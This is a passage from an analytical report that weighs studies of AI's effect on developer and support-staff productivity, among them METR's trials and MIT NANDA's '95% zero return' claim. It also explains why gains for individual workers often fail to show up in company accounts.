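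Some of that increase would have happened anyway. Developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers could use difference-in-differences to estimate its effect. They estimated that AI had raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compared developers only with people who had not yet started, put the average effect at about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Their evidence for growth is fairly strong, since output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and doubled only after about nine months.

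The company had published its target, so developers had a reason to inflate the count. They don't seem to have done so by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Most of the gain came in newer code. Output rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. A bank whose systems are decades old might therefore gain much less.

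With more code to review, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review became more common. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality didn't collapse. But a reversal is only the most obvious kind of failure, and the study did not measure the value of the new code.

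*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft's early-2026 rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The researchers followed engineers who used either tool in the second week of January. They used the output of colleagues who never used the tools to estimate how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without them. Over the next 115 days, the engineers merged 24% more pull requests than estimated, with a range of 14.5% to 33.7%. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened three months earlier and found no effect, as expected.

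These engineers already had AI inside their code editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding agents to those tools. They also chose to start early, and the method can't fully correct for that. The researchers disclose that they work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. This matters most for their finding that engineers gained about twice as much from GitHub's Copilot CLI as from Claude Code.

In principle, randomised trials avoid the problem of keen volunteers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers in early 2025 and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a range from 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

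That result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people working on code they knew very well. METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new ones took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

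METR considers these new estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Those are the tasks where AI would probably have saved the most time. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

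The support company would face the same difficulty if it waited too long to run a trial. Once its staff depend on the assistant, it may not find enough of them willing to work without it. The original METR trial also showed that skilled people can misjudge whether AI helps or hinders their own work, so an executive's estimate of its effect on a whole firm deserves little weight without other evidence.

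### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, is the best-known study of AI in customer support. It covers about 5,200 support agents at a large software company, which introduced an AI assistant to different groups at different times. The assistant suggested replies, and the agents decided whether to use them. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour. New and less skilled agents gained the most, while the most experienced worked slightly faster with a small drop in quality.

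With the support company's invented figures, a 15% gain would reduce the staff cost of a ticket from $4 to about $3.48. That would save $52,000 a month on 100,000 tickets, less than the $90,000 of staff time that the company's assistant saves by answering customers directly. But an employee who reads all of the AI's suggestions can catch a wrong answer before the customer sees it.

The study provides little evidence about assistants that work without staff, the use that the Tokenomics Foundation's roadmap starts from. The tool it covers also predates ChatGPT, so current models might do much better. But a company that has already trained its staff well has less to gain from a tool that mostly helps beginners.

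### The claim that 95% of companies get no return

In July 2025, MIT's Project NANDA published *The GenAI Divide*, which said that 95% of organisations were getting zero return from generative AI, despite $30 billion to $40 billion of investment. Newspapers and investors repeated the number widely, often as a finding that 95% of AI projects fail.

The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly described AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. None of these is a random sample of companies. If the figure came from the interviews alone, the successful 5% would be two or three organisations.

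The 5% figure is also narrow, because it counts only organisations that had successfully put a specialised AI tool into use. About 60% had looked into such tools and 20% had piloted one, so roughly a quarter of those that tried one succeeded. The other 80% never ran a pilot, so they shouldn't be counted as failures. In the same research, 40% of organisations had successfully put general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT into use.

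A tool counted as a success only if its users or executives judged that it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The researchers didn't examine the companies' accounts. A tool that saved money would count as a failure if nobody had measured the savings, and most companies have trouble measuring them. The result should have been described as "no measured return" rather than "zero return".

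Project NANDA develops technology for networks of AI agents, and the report recommended systems that remember and learn, which agents are meant to do. The project, like the members of the Tokenomics Foundation, therefore had an interest in how companies understood the problem, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

Similar headlines continue to appear. In October, Moore (2026) reported in *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms* that only technology firms were benefiting so far. The survey by Yotzov and colleagues better supports a pessimistic view, because they asked thousands of firms directly about productivity. But it covers the three years up to early 2026, when many of those firms used AI very little.

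### Why workers can gain when company accounts don't

A programmer's output can rise by 46% while the firm reports no change in productivity, because AI usually speeds up one part of one group's work. Suppose that in a hypothetical company, programmers spend a third of their time writing code, AI halves that time, and programmers account for 12% of payroll. The programmers save a sixth of their time, and the company saves at most 2% of its payroll.

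Light use limits the gain further. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled what they got done in that time, it would add less than 4% to the output of a 40-hour week.

Work can also pile up at the next step. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers became the bottleneck, so the company handed more of the checking to software. If it had kept human review at the old level, it would have needed more reviewers, or finished code would have waited longer. Customers benefit from a programmer's output only after someone has checked it, released it and persuaded them to use it.

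Saved time that never becomes cash doesn't appear in the accounts, and even a gain that does become cash can be too small to see. The support company's gain of $60,000 a month is 1.2% of its $5 million in monthly sales. If sales normally vary by 5%, or $250,000, from month to month, nobody could find the assistant's effect by looking at total profit.

Companies may also have to reorganise before they benefit from AI. Research on the computers that businesses bought between the 1970s and the 1990s found that they raised productivity only where companies also changed how people worked and who made decisions. AI could follow the same course, and the executives who expect gains over the next three years are in effect predicting that it will. But a company could use the same comparison to justify any investment that hasn't paid off yet, so it needs to decide in advance when it would stop waiting.

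Finally, the studies and surveys look at different companies. He and colleagues studied a company that put no limit on tokens and encouraged everyone to experiment, and they regard its results as an upper bound. A survey of firms counts such a company once, alongside others that bought a few subscriptions and left them unused.

### Which studies counted the cost

A study has to set the benefit against the full cost of the AI to show a return. None of the main ones did:

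| Study | Benefit measured | Costs set against it |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Pull requests per developer | Tokens for one of two coding tools |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Merged pull requests per engineer | None |
| METR | Developers' time per task | None |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Issues resolved per hour | None |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives' estimates of productivity | None |

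He et al. came closest to measuring returns on AI spending. They found that between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose by about 70%. Spending on the tool per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold.

A more useful comparison is with salaries. If AI raised output by 46%, about 14 of each developer's 44 monthly pull requests were due to it, at a token cost of roughly $61 each. Suppose a developer costs the company $15,000 a month (an invented figure). The 30 pull requests that the developer would have written without AI then cost $500 each. If the true gain was only 14%, the extra pull requests cost about $157 each in tokens, and the others cost $386 each.

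By either estimate, the tokens were cheap if the extra pull requests were worth as much as the rest. The calculation leaves out the cost of the second coding tool, Cursor, and of reviewers' time, though each reviewer now had twice as many pull requests.
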